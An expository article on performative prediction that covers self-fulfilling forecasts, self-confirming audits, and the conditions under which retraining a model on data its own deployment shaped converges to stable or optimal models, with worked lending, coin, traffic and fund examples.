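# Performative prediction and self-confirming proxies: how an evaluator that acts on its target can lose track of it

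## Predictions that change their outcomes, and the terms needed to discuss them

Performative prediction occurs when publishing a forecast, or acting on it, changes the data or outcomes being forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) introduces the subject with a simplified lending example. A bank estimates that an applicant has an elevated risk of default, so it charges a high interest rate. The higher repayments then make default more likely. If the bank fitted its model to older loans with lower interest rates, the model understates the risk, because the data from those loans doesn't include the effect of the higher rate.

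The target is the quantity one cares about, here whether the applicant repays. A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the target, such as the applicant's record of paying bills on time. The evaluator is whatever issues the predictions, scores or rewards that guide action. It may be a person or an institution, but here it is the bank's scoring model. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the model is well calibrated, about one in ten of the loans it gives a 10% risk of default will default.

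A self-fulfilling prediction makes its own outcome more likely, as the bank's did. A self-defeating prediction makes its outcome less likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, give the example of a traffic service that predicts a quiet road and so fills it with drivers. An evaluator and the checks on it are "self-confirming" when the checks run on data that the evaluator's own actions shaped, and keep passing whether or not the evaluator tracks its target. For example, a bank might refuse everyone its model scores as risky and then audit the model on the loans it made. The audit will never find a good borrower the bank turned away, however many there were.

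### Coming true and passing a check

A prediction is self-fulfilling only if it helps cause the outcome it predicts. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, the sociologist Michael Biggs (2011) gives the example of a teacher who believes a student has great ability and therefore teaches the student better, which causes the student to do well. The belief counts as self-fulfilling if the student would have done worse had the teacher believed the student mediocre. Biggs excludes cases where the teacher sees improvement that didn't happen, which are confirmation bias.

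Biggs also adds a condition that Merton, who coined the term, had left implicit. At least some of the people involved must mistake the order of cause and effect, thinking that the belief reflects how things already stood. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to, but they know that this is the reason, so Biggs does not count the convention as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

An audit can miss such a misreading. Suppose a group of the bank's applicants would default 10% of the time at the ordinary interest rate, but the model predicts 20%. The bank therefore charges them a higher rate, which raises their default rate to 20%. After a thousand such loans, the bank counts 200 defaults and finds the model perfectly calibrated. If the model had predicted 10%, the bank would have charged the ordinary rate, counted 100 defaults and found the model just as well calibrated. The bank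 therefore can't use calibration alone to choose between the two predictions.

Whether the 20% is an error depends on the target. It correctly forecasts default on the terms the bank offered, but it is double the risk these people posed before the bank set its terms, and that earlier risk is what would justify the high rate.

In this example the prediction is self-fulfilling and the evaluator is self-confirming, but either can happen without the other. The bank that audits only its own approvals passes its audit even if its refusals don't change anyone's ability to repay. Conversely, if the bank in this example charged a random sample of the same applicants the ordinary rate, it would see 10% of them default, and the check would fail even though the prediction had fulfilled itself for everyone else.

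### What can move

When a check passes in such a loop, it helps to ask whether the outcome, the proxy, the evidence or the evaluator changed to make it pass.

In the loan example, the prediction changes the outcome. The same happens when a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, which leads the visitor to click on it. An observer with a suitable comparison group could detect these effects in the target itself.

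The proxy can change while the target stays the same. Perdomo and colleagues connect performative prediction to older work on strategic classification, which studies people who learn how a decision rule works and change their features before it classifies them. An applicant who hears that the bank counts open credit cards can close a few without becoming any more likely to repay. Paying off debts instead may improve both the score and the real risk, so gaming and genuine change are not always easy to separate. The general warning about proxies is Goodhart's law. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for purposes of control. Later writers have distinguished several variants of the law.

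The evidence changes when the evaluator's decisions determine which cases are observed. The bank that audits only its approvals, for example, has a sample selected by its model's decisions, even if borrowers are as creditworthy as before and applicants' records are accurate.

Suppose the bank trains its model to reproduce its loan officers' decisions, the officers start deferring to the model, and the bank retrains the model on their latest decisions. Agreement between the officers and the model will climb towards 100%. If the bank uses that agreement to evaluate accuracy, the model will pass because it and the officers have converged, and the evaluation will not have checked whether borrowers repay. Rewarding a language model for matching its own most common answer has much the same structure.

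Real cases combine these effects. With one model, a lender can raise its borrowers' risk of default, encourage applicants to game the score, and fail to learn whether the people it refuses would have repaid. Distinguishing the effects is still useful because they need different remedies. Approving a random sample of applicants would provide the missing repayment data but would do little to stop gaming.

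### Morgenstern's pessimism and Merton's bank

The worry predates machine learning by decades. In 1928, when many of his contemporaries were eager to chart the economy with new statistical methods, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount it, he objected that any forecast published with enough authority would cause economic activity that changed the outcome it predicted. One of his illustrations was a chase between Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty. Holmes should leave the train early if Moriarty expects him at the terminus, but Moriarty can expect that too, so the reasoning has no end. Morgenstern later founded game theory with John von Neumann.

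Twenty years later, Robert K. Merton named the phenomenon in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In his parable, set in 1932, a rumour spreads that the fictional Last National Bank is insolvent. The bank is solvent, but enough depositors believe the rumour and withdraw their money to ruin it. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as an originally false definition of a situation that evokes behaviour which makes it true. He contrasted this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. He also saw that checking the prediction against events can perpetuate the error, because "the prophet will cite the actual course of events as proof".

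Merton used the parable to introduce his real subject, racial discrimination. White trade unionists of his day kept Black workers out of their unions on the ground that Black workers broke strikes. Shut out of the unions and of many jobs, Black workers had few alternatives to strikebreaking, which the unionists then cited as grounds for the exclusion. In industries where Black workers had been admitted to the unions, they had virtually stopped breaking strikes, which gave Merton some evidence that exclusion caused the strikebreaking. His example about schooling is weaker. Merton held that whites withheld education funds because they believed Black children were inferior, but Biggs suspects that this belief was more of a rationalisation for hatred and fear. If so, correcting the belief would not have released the funds, and the case fails the counterfactual test.

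Merton discussed self-defeating predictions only in a footnote, where he called them "suicidal". The word "performative" entered the discussion through sociologists who studied how economic theories shape markets. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) summarises the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's three grades of performativity: people merely use a model (generic), the model changes what they do (effective), or its use makes the world more like the model (Barnesian). The standard example of a model that became true through its use is the Black-Scholes-Merton model of option prices (partly named after Merton's son), which shaped how traders behaved.

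### Why a correct public forecast can exist

In separate 1954 papers, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, responded to the claim that publishing a forecast must make it wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which don't affect the outcome because the forecaster keeps them to himself. They then asked when a public prediction can come true despite the reaction it causes.

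Let P be the published forecast and R(P) the outcome after people react to it, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A forecast is correct if R(P) = P, in which case it is called a fixed point.

Simon was interested in voters who rally to a front-runner or to an underdog. Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Suppose also that each percentage point by which a published forecast exceeds 50% lowers the candidate's share by a quarter of a point, because some voters sympathize with the rival. Then R(P) = 0.60 − 0.25 × (P − 0.50). A pollster who publishes the private forecast of 60% will be wrong, because the candidate will get 57.5%, but a published forecast of 58% will be correct.

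Such a forecast exists whenever R is continuous, not only with the numbers above. Outcomes lie between 0 and 1, so R(P) − P is at least 0 when P = 0 and at most 0 when P = 1. By the intermediate value theorem, it must equal 0 for some P from 0 to 1, and at that P the forecast equals the outcome. On a graph of outcome against forecast, this is where the curve R meets the diagonal. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which the 1954 papers used, extends the argument to several quantities at once.

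When people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as drivers avoiding a jam would, the curve R falls from left to right and can meet the diagonal only once. When people follow one another, as depositors do in a bank run, R rises and may meet the diagonal several times. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, calls the first group "hermits" and the second "trackers". He finds that where nearly everybody is a tracker and believes the forecaster, a public forecast can be correct even when no correct private forecast was possible.

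Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction were those of private prediction. That seems too quick because, as Palacio-Vera objects, the forecaster can compute the right forecast from their model only by knowing the whole of R, including how far the public will believe the announcement. Each degree of belief gives a different curve with a different crossing. Their proof establishes that a correct forecast exists but gives no procedure for finding it. Seventy years later, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) showed that an algorithm can find calibrated forecasts efficiently by publishing predictions and observing what follows, at least where predictions influence only outcomes and not people's features.

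Continuity is also a real restriction. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports the sociologist Richard Henshel's view that assuming smooth reactions misdescribes social life, so the 1954 theorem rarely applies. Perdomo gives a plausible example of a jump. School counsellors often give extra attention to students whose predicted chances fall below a fixed threshold, so a tiny change in the forecast can switch the help on or off. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that, in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster draws on a very narrow class of data.

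The idea was still influential. John Muth built on the 1954 proofs in his 1961 theory of rational expectations, in which people's forecasts match the predictions of the economic model that describes them. Modigliani and Simon themselves, however, were known to disapprove of that theory.

A forecaster who has found a crossing may not want to stay there. In the loan example, the curve meets the diagonal at 10% and again at 20%, and both forecasts are correct once made, but the 10% forecast leaves half as many people in default. It is also more accurate when scored by squared error, because a correct forecast of probability p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at 10% and 0.16 at 20%.

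Perdomo gives a more extreme example. Suppose the true chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast whenever the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. The curve jumps across the diagonal at 50%, so no single forecast is correct. But a forecaster who picks at random between 50% and slightly more will match the outcomes on average, and will come arbitrarily close to passing every calibration test that varies smoothly with the forecast. The event then has about a 50% chance of happening, so the expected squared error is about 0.25, essentially the worst that any forecast can do in this setting. A forecaster who always announced 0% would be off by one percentage point, with an expected squared error of 0.01.

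## What happens when a model is retrained on its own effects

A forecaster who doesn't know how people will react can still look for a correct forecast by trial and error. In the election example, a published forecast of 60% gave the candidate 57.5% of the vote. Suppose the country could rerun the same election many times, and the pollster published each result as the next forecast. A forecast of 57.5% would give 58.1%, a forecast of 58.1% would give just under 58%, and the forecasts would approach the correct one, 58%.

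Companies do something similar whenever they retrain a model on recent data. Engineers tend to see retraining as a chore they must do because the world drifts away from the old data. In a 2020 paper, Perdomo and colleagues pointed out that the model itself may cause some of the drift, in which case retraining can reach a point where it no longer changes the model. They worked out conditions under which this happens.

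### The framework

A model's parameters, written θ, are the numbers that determine its predictions, such as the weights in a credit score. A loss function ℓ(Z; θ) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on one data point Z, made up of a person's features and outcome. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that data points come from one fixed distribution and looks for the θ with the lowest average loss over that distribution.

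Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed data distribution with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that appears once the model with parameters θ is in use. The map never changes, so a bank that deploys the same model in March and October is assumed to face the same distribution both times. The framework therefore leaves out recessions and every other outside cause of drift.

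The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ).

This quantity is hard to minimise because θ appears in it twice, once in the loss and once in the distribution. The "decoupled" performative risk, DPR(θ, θ′), separates the two roles. It is the expected loss of model θ′ on the data that model θ produced. Retraining fixes θ at the current model and picks the θ′ that minimises DPR(θ, θ′). Repeating this, with a full optimisation each time, is called repeated risk minimization.

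A model θ is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model, which means that no θ′ does better than θ on the data from D(θ). A model is performatively optimal if it minimizes DPR(θ, θ), which means that no other model does better when each is evaluated on the data it would produce. Neither property implies the other.

Stability is also easier to check than optimality. In their survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out that stability is a property of a single model. A bank can deploy its model, collect the new data, retrain and see whether the parameters change. To certify that the model is optimal, the bank would have to know how every alternative would have performed on the data that alternative would have caused, and it has no such data for models it never deployed.

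The last ingredient is a measure of how strongly the data respond to the model. Picture a distribution as a heap of earth spread over the possible data points. The Wasserstein-1 distance, or earth mover's distance, between two distributions is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it travels. For example, if a bank's default rate rises from 10% to 12% and nothing else changes, 2% of the earth moves one unit, from "repaid" (0) to "defaulted" (1), and the distance is 0.02. A distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models,

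W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε × ‖θ − θ′‖,

where ‖θ − θ′‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two sets of parameters. If ε = 0, the model has no effect on its data and the problem reduces to ordinary supervised learning.

### A coin that responds to the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin. Before each toss, the forecaster sees a feature X, which is either +1 or −1, and announces ½ + θX as the probability of heads. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the bias due to the feature alone and ε is the bias the forecast adds per unit of θ.

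Let μ and ε both be 0.2, and consider only tosses with X = +1, since the others are a mirror image. Before anyone publishes a forecast, the coin lands heads 70% of the time, so the first model has θ = 0.2 and forecasts 70%. Publishing that forecast raises the chance of heads to 74%. Retraining on the new tosses gives θ = 0.24 and a forecast of 74%, which raises the chance to 74.8%. The next model has θ = 0.248, and the sequence approaches μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. At that value the forecast is 75% and the coin lands heads 75% of the time, so the model is stable.

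The optimal model is different. When the true probability is p, the expected squared error of a forecast f is p(1 − p) + (p − f)². The first term comes from the coin's randomness, and the second from the forecast's error in the probability. Substituting the formulas for p and f and minimising over θ gives θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.333.

| Model | θ | Announced chance of heads | True chance once announced | Expected squared error |
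|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before any forecast | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The stable model predicts the coin's chance of heads exactly. The optimal model overstates that chance by almost seven percentage points but scores better, because its exaggeration pushes the chance further from 50% and so makes the coin easier to predict. Starting from the stable model, a small exaggeration always improves the score, because the penalty for misstatement grows with the square of the exaggeration and is negligible at first, while the coin becomes more predictable straight away.

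*Performative Prediction made practical*, a recent explainer from ICLR Blogposts, splits the slope of the performative risk into two parts, one from changing the model on fixed data and one from changing the data under a fixed model. In the interior of the parameter range, the first part is zero at a stable point, while the two parts cancel at an optimal point, which is where the exaggeration should stop. For the coin at θ = 0.333, raising θ slightly increases the risk by 0.133 per unit through worse fit and reduces it by 0.133 per unit through greater predictability.

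Ordinary retraining only accounts for the first part, so it moves away from the optimum. Suppose a forecaster starts with the optimal model, which forecasts 83.3%, and retrains on the resulting tosses. On those tosses, changing the forecast to 76.7% appears to reduce the expected error from 0.1833 to 0.1789. But announcing 76.7% lowers the chance of heads to 75.3%, which makes the expected error 0.1860. Further rounds of retraining lead back to the stable model.

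Whether the "optimal" model is better depends on the target. If the forecaster wants to know the chance of heads, the stable model is better because it gives that chance, which the optimal model doesn't. The optimal model is better only for someone who cares about the score itself or has a separate reason to want predictable coins.

Sometimes the stable forecast is also the optimal one. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that predicts the length of a drive, where a longer predicted time keeps some drivers off the road. Suppose the trip takes 30 minutes in dry weather, rain adds 12, and each minute by which the forecast exceeds 30 shortens the trip by 0.2 minutes. In the rain, a forecast of 42 minutes leads to a trip of 39.6. Publishing 39.6 leads to 40.08, and the forecasts settle at 40, which is both stable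 and optimal. The weather and the forecast fully determine the trip time in this example, so a correct forecast has zero error. In the coin example, the stable and optimal forecasts differ because the forecast changes how uncertain the outcome is as well as which outcome is likelier.

### When retraining converges

The central theorem in Perdomo and colleagues' paper puts two conditions on the loss. It must be β-jointly smooth, which means that its slope with respect to θ changes gradually: if θ or the data point moves by one unit, the slope changes by at most β. It must also be γ-strongly convex. This means that, as a function of θ, it curves upward everywhere at least as much as a parabola whose second derivative is γ, so it has a single lowest point. If the distribution map is ε-sensitive and

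ε < γ/β,

then retraining converges to a stable model from any starting point, and there is only one such model.

The proof takes two models a distance d apart and examines how that distance changes when each is retrained on its own data.

1. By sensitivity, the two distributions they produce are at most εd apart.
2. By smoothness, the slope of the average loss at any given θ therefore differs between the two distributions by at most βεd.
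3. By strong convexity, a difference of that size in the slope can shift the lowest point by at most βεd/γ.

So the retrained models are at most εβ/γ times as far apart as the original ones. When that factor is below 1, retraining is a contraction, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that repeated retraining converges to a single fixed point, the stable model. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

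In the coin example with squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the bound's condition is ε < 1 and its factor is ε itself, or 0.2. The successive models 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248 are 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002 from the stable value, so each retraining divides the distance by five.

Convergence can be slow when the factor εβ/γ is close to 1. If the factor is 0.2, the theorem guarantees that a model starting 0.05 from the stable point will come within 0.0001 of it after eight rounds. If the factor is 0.99, the guarantee requires 622 rounds, too many to be useful to a lender that must wait a year or more to observe defaults. Measuring the parameters in different units would not help. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that rescaling changes ε, β and γ together but leaves εβ/γ the same.

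The condition also explains why the lending example in the previous section had two self-consistent forecasts, 10% and 20%. The outcome changed by as much as the prediction between the two, so ε was at least 1. For squared error, the theorem guarantees a unique stable model only when ε is below 1.

A stable model can exist even when the theorem doesn't apply. Perdomo and colleagues prove that one exists whenever the loss is convex and continuous, the map is ε-sensitive for some ε, however large, and the parameters are confined to a closed and bounded range. Like the 1954 theorems about public forecasts, this result doesn't imply that any particular procedure will find a stable model.

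Perdomo and colleagues show that if the loss also changes at a limited rate as the data change, stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. For the coin, this bound is 0.4 and the actual distance is 0.083. Retraining therefore ends up near the optimum when performative effects are weak, but when they are strong, the bound may be too loose to be useful and a stable model can perform poorly.

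### What breaks without the conditions

In the simplest failure, the outcome jumps when the forecast crosses a threshold. Suppose a forecaster picks a number θ between 0 and 1 and is scored by squared error. The outcome is certain to be 1 if θ is below ½ and certain to be 0 otherwise. A forecaster who announces 1 sees the outcome 0 and retrains to 0, then sees the outcome 1 and retrains to 1. The forecasts alternate forever, and each has a squared error of 1, the worst possible. No stable model exists, but the optimal model is θ = ½, with a squared error of 0.25.

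This map isn't ε-sensitive for any ε, because an arbitrarily small change in θ across the threshold moves the outcome by a full unit. Real decisions often have such thresholds, as when the school counsellors step in below a fixed predicted chance. Averaging over many people may smooth out the jump if their scores differ, but the single-number example involves no averaging.

Smooth responses don't guarantee that retraining converges either. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with the loss βyθ, where θ lies between −1 and 1 and the outcome y always equals εθ. The loss is linear in θ, so it is convex but has no curvature. If θ is 0.1, the outcome is slightly positive, so the loss is lowest at θ = −1. Deploying −1 makes the outcome negative, which moves the lowest loss to θ = 1. Retraining then alternates between −1 and 1, however small ε is. The model θ = 0 is stable and even optimal, but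 retraining never reaches it unless it starts there.

Strong convexity prevents this behaviour because it limits how far the best model can move when the data change a little. In ordinary supervised learning, a convex loss without strong convexity usually just slows optimisation, but when a model is retrained on its own effects, it can stop retraining from converging. One remedy is to add a quadratic penalty on large parameters, which supplies the missing curvature. Retraining then minimises the penalised loss, which may differ from the loss the deployer cares about.

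A third example shows that the limit γ/β is exact. Take squared error and an outcome that always equals 1 + εθ. Each retrained model then equals 1 plus ε times the last one. With ε = 0.5, a forecaster who starts from 0 announces 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and approaches the stable value 2. With ε = 1, the forecasts rise without limit through 1, 2, 3 and so on, and no stable value exists. With ε = 2, there is a stable value at −1, but the forecasts go 1, 3, 7, 15 and move further and further away from it.

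Perdomo and colleagues also construct a loss with a kink, which violates smoothness and makes retraining oscillate between two values. So retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is dropped. It can still converge on many problems that violate a condition, because the limit describes the worst case among all problems with the same β, γ and ε.

### A simulated lender

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a simulated bank that predicts default with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes from a weighted sum of features. They used real data on 18,357 people, 45% of whom had defaulted, from a public credit-scoring dataset released for a Kaggle competition. Each person had ten features, and simulated applicants could change three of them: the share of their available credit that they used, their number of open credit lines and their number of real-estate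 loans.

Applicants want a low predicted risk but pay a cost for changing their features, equal to the squared size of the change divided by 2ε. Balancing the two, each applicant changes every alterable feature by ε times the weight the bank gives it, in the direction that lowers the score:

new feature = old feature − ε × weight.

A large ε therefore means that applicants can change their features easily. If two models' weights differ by some amount, the resulting features differ by at most ε times that amount, so this map is ε-sensitive by construction. Changing features doesn't affect whether an applicant defaults, so the experiment is a case of pure gaming. Applicants start each round with their original features. WhyNot, the software package that contains the simulator, has an option for applicants to keep their altered features, but the paper's experiment doesn't use it.

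The experiment compared ε = 0.01, 1, 100 and 1000. Only ε = 0.01 satisfied the theorem's condition that ε be less than γ/β, because γ/β was at most about 0.027 with the penalty the researchers used. Retraining settled within a few rounds for small ε and diverged for large ε. In a reduced version with two features, retraining converged close to the optimal model at ε = 25, hundreds of times the theorem's limit, but oscillated without converging at ε = 100.

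The failures at large ε also need careful interpretation. The researchers scaled every feature to have a standard deviation of 1, so at ε = 100 a weight of only 0.1 would lead every applicant to shift that feature by ten standard deviations, which real borrowers seem unlikely to do. In another respect, the simulated gaming is mild. Changing a feature is equally difficult for everyone, so good and bad borrowers shift by the same amount, and the altered features are as informative about default as the originals. If bad borrowers gamed more than good ones, retraining would probably work less well.

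Such a simulation can confirm the mathematics, but it provides no evidence about how real borrowers respond, because the researchers chose how its borrowers react. Six years later, Kehrenberg and colleagues still knew of no real-world dataset that records a distribution map. To build one, a lender would have to deploy many different models and record how each affected its applicants, which would be expensive and possibly unethical. The record would cover only the models the lender had tried, and would become useless if the lender switched to a different kind of model.

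People may also not respond to parameters at all. Applicants rarely know the weights in a credit model. They see their own score or decision, and perhaps hear which habits the bank rewards. Kehrenberg and colleagues therefore treat a map that depends on the exact θ as a mathematical convenience that is more general than most real situations need.

### Gradient steps, limited data and neural networks

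Repeated risk minimization assumes that the deployer has unlimited data in every round and uses it to find the best model. A less demanding alternative is to take a single gradient step, a small move of θ in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, and then redeploy. Perdomo and colleagues showed that this also converges, but their proof needed a stricter limit on ε. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues removed the need for the stricter limit by proving that gradient steps of a suitable size converge whenever ε < γ/β. They also proved that when ε is at or above γ/β, the method can fail to converge whatever the step sizes.

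Limited data were a bigger difficulty. In the first analysis, the number of samples needed per round grew exponentially with the number of dimensions in the data. Halving the tolerated error could double the requirement for each dimension, so data with ten features and an outcome could need about 2,000 times as many samples. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues avoided this exponential growth by analysing stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model on one example at a time. The method converges even if the deployer releases a new model after every example. After k deployments, the error bound is proportional to 1/k, which is the usual rate for problems with no performative effects.

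But releasing a model is expensive for most companies, so Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also studied a "lazy" schedule that updates the model on many examples between releases. This requires far fewer releases but more data. In their experiments, immediate release generally worked better when performative effects were weak, and the lazy schedule when they were strong. That seems plausible, since refining the estimate before the next release should help more when each release shifts the data a lot.

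Most large models today are neural networks, whose losses are not convex in the parameters, so none of these guarantees covers them directly. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel trace the problem to the assumption that the data depend on the model's parameters, and assume instead that they depend on its predictions. Two networks with different weights but identical outputs then produce the same data, which is also closer to how an applicant would experience the networks.

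### Slow populations and several learners

The basic framework assumes that people finish reacting before the next round of training. Traffic may adjust to a new navigation system within hours, but borrowers can take years to learn what a lender rewards. The usual extension replaces the distribution map with a transition map, which takes the deployed model and the current distribution and returns the next distribution. For a state to be stable, the population must have stopped changing under the current model, and that model must be the best one for the current population.

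Suppose the coin from earlier moves only halfway towards its new bias in each round. The first forecast of 70% now raises the chance of heads to 72% instead of 74%, and the next two rounds of retraining raise it to 73.2% and then 73.9%. The forecasts still approach 75%, but each round leaves 60% of the remaining distance instead of 20%. A deployer who knew the final value could forecast 75% immediately, but that forecast would be wrong until the coin's bias reached 75%. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe methods of searching for good models to use in the meantime, but they know of no solution to the delay if the deployer can learn about the population only by waiting for real data.

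Other learners can matter as much as delay. In the earlier example, the outcome was 1 + εθ. With two forecasters, it could be 1 + 0.6θ₁ + 0.6θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are their forecasts. If the second forecaster always announces 0, the first converges to 2.5 as it retrains. If both start at 0 and retrain at the same time, they announce 1, then 2.2, then 3.64, and never settle, because their combined sensitivity is 1.2, which is above the limit of 1. Each could correctly measure its own influence as 0.6 and wrongly conclude that retraining was safe. Several banks that score the same borrowers could be in this position, and none would detect it by experimenting on its own model alone.

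### Performative reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, by acting in an environment and collecting rewards. Performative prediction fits this description if the choice of model is the action and low loss is the reward. Kehrenberg and colleagues compare the version without memory to a bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines and learns only what the chosen one pays. A bank that deploys a model learns more than the gambler does, because it sees the whole distribution of data that results. It can work out how any other model would have scored on that data, but not on the data the other model would have caused.

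The version with a transition map has a state, the current population, which makes it closer to full reinforcement learning. Kehrenberg and colleagues argue that even in this version, specially designed algorithms are more efficient than general-purpose ones because they can use the data observed at each step.

In performative reinforcement learning, deploying a policy can also change the rules that link actions to results. Ordinarily, a policy affects which situations the program encounters, but those rules stay fixed. A route-planning program might learn that a back road saves ten minutes, but once thousands of cars follow its directions, the same turn leads to a queue. Retraining means finding the best policy for the environment as the last policy left it, and a policy is stable if retraining returns it unchanged.

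The difficulty from the linear-loss example recurs here. For a fixed environment, expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. A slight change in the traffic can therefore switch the best policy from sending everyone down the back road to sending no one down it. A strongly convex penalty on those frequencies makes the best policy change gradually, and if the environment isn't too sensitive to the policy, the contraction argument applies again. The penalty favours policies that spread cars over both roads, so the resulting stable policy may earn less reward than another policy would, even in the environment it has created.

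## When retraining settles on a bad model

Retraining compares a stable model with other models only on the data the stable model produces, so it can miss a model that would do better on the data produced by its own deployment. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that nothing a deployer observes at a stable point can refute the belief that the model is optimal. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, compare such a model to a person in an online echo chamber, who hears only agreement and can't tell whether their ideas would hold up elsewhere. They also prove that a stable model can be the worst one available, even when the loss is well behaved and retraining converges to that model from any starting point.

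### An example where retraining finds the worst model

In their example, the model is a single number θ and the data are a single number z, which always equals εθ. The loss is

ℓ(z; θ) = −βθz + (γ/2)θ².

Let β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, and suppose a fund publishes its position θ in a share, from −1 (a full bet that the price will fall) to 1 (a full bet that it will rise). Other investors copy the fund, so the price moves by z = 0.75θ. The fund earns θz from the price move and pays θ²/2 in trading costs, so its loss, the negative of its profit, is θ²/2 − θz.

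Suppose the fund starts with a position of 1. The price rises by 0.75 and the fund makes 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. It then works out which position would have earned the most from a rise of 0.75. For a fixed z, the profit θz − θ²/2 is highest at θ = z, so the fund cuts its position to 0.75 and expects to make 0.281. But investors copy the smaller position, so the price rises by only 0.5625 and the fund makes 0.141.

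| Round | Position θ | Price move z | Expected profit | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | – | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.281 | 0.141 |
| 3 | 0.5625 | 0.4219 | 0.158 | 0.079 |
| 4 | 0.4219 | 0.3164 | 0.089 | 0.044 |

Each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so the position shrinks towards 0. At 0 the price doesn't move, and the fund correctly concludes that no other position would have made money from an unchanged price. But the performative risk is −0.75θ² + 0.5θ² = −0.25θ², which is highest at θ = 0. Any other position would have moved the price and earned more, and the best positions are 1 and −1. The gap between the stable model and the best one grows with the range of positions. If θ could go from −10 to 10, the gap would be 25 instead of 0.25.

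A fund that kept records would see its profits fall every round, each time to half of what it had expected. That should make it suspicious, although it could easily blame the market. A fund that started at 0 would have no such warning.

The stable position is an accurate forecast. The loss in this example equals ½(θ − z)² − ½z². The first term is the error of θ as a prediction of z, and it is zero at the stable point. The second term lowers the loss when the price moves far in either direction. Retraining treats z as fixed, so it reduces the first term and ignores its own effect on the second.

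The same can happen with ordinary squared error. If the coin in the previous section had no bias of its own and ε were 0.75, retraining would again multiply θ by 0.75 each round, and the forecast would settle at 50%. That forecast would be exactly right, but its expected squared error of 0.25 would be the highest of any model, because a fair coin is the hardest to predict. Announcing 100% when the feature is +1 and 0% when it is −1 would overstate the coin's bias but halve the error to 0.125.

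### Two thresholds

For general ε, the risk in the fund example is (½ − ε)θ². The stable model at 0 is therefore the best model when ε is below 0.5 and the worst when ε is above 0.5. The retraining process looks similar in both cases. With ε = 0.4 or ε = 0.6, it shrinks θ by a constant factor each round until θ settles at 0, where further retraining leaves the model unchanged. With ε = 1.25, which is above the limit for guaranteed convergence, retraining moves θ away from 0 until it reaches 1 or −1, which are the best models.

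Miller and colleagues show that 0.5 is a case of a more general threshold, γ/(2β), which is half the limit below which retraining converges. Below this threshold, and under one further condition, the performative risk is guaranteed to be convex. Every local minimum of a convex risk is also a global minimum, so a deployer who keeps moving downhill will reach the optimum. Convexity of the loss isn't enough to ensure this, because it only describes how the loss changes with θ on fixed data, and changing θ also changes the data.

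The further condition, mixture dominance, compares two datasets built from any two models. The first pools equal amounts of data from deploying each model separately. The second comes from deploying a single model with parameters halfway between the two. Mixture dominance requires that any fixed model's expected loss on the second dataset be no higher than its expected loss on the first. The same must hold for every other proportion, such as 30% of one model and 70% of the other. In terms of the decoupled risk DPR(θ, θ′), the risk must be convex in θ, the model that produces the data, as well as in θ′, the model under evaluation.

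Under these conditions, the performative risk curves upward by at least γ − 2εβ. When the functions are smooth, this follows from adding up the ways in which θ affects the curvature of DPR(θ, θ):

- Changing the model under evaluation contributes at least γ, by strong convexity.
- Changing the model that produces the data contributes at least 0, by mixture dominance.
- The interaction between the two contributes at least −εβ. It counts twice, because both arguments change together.

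In retraining, the deployer holds the data fixed while choosing the next model, so the interaction between model and data counts only once. The limit for convergence is therefore γ/β, twice the limit for convexity.

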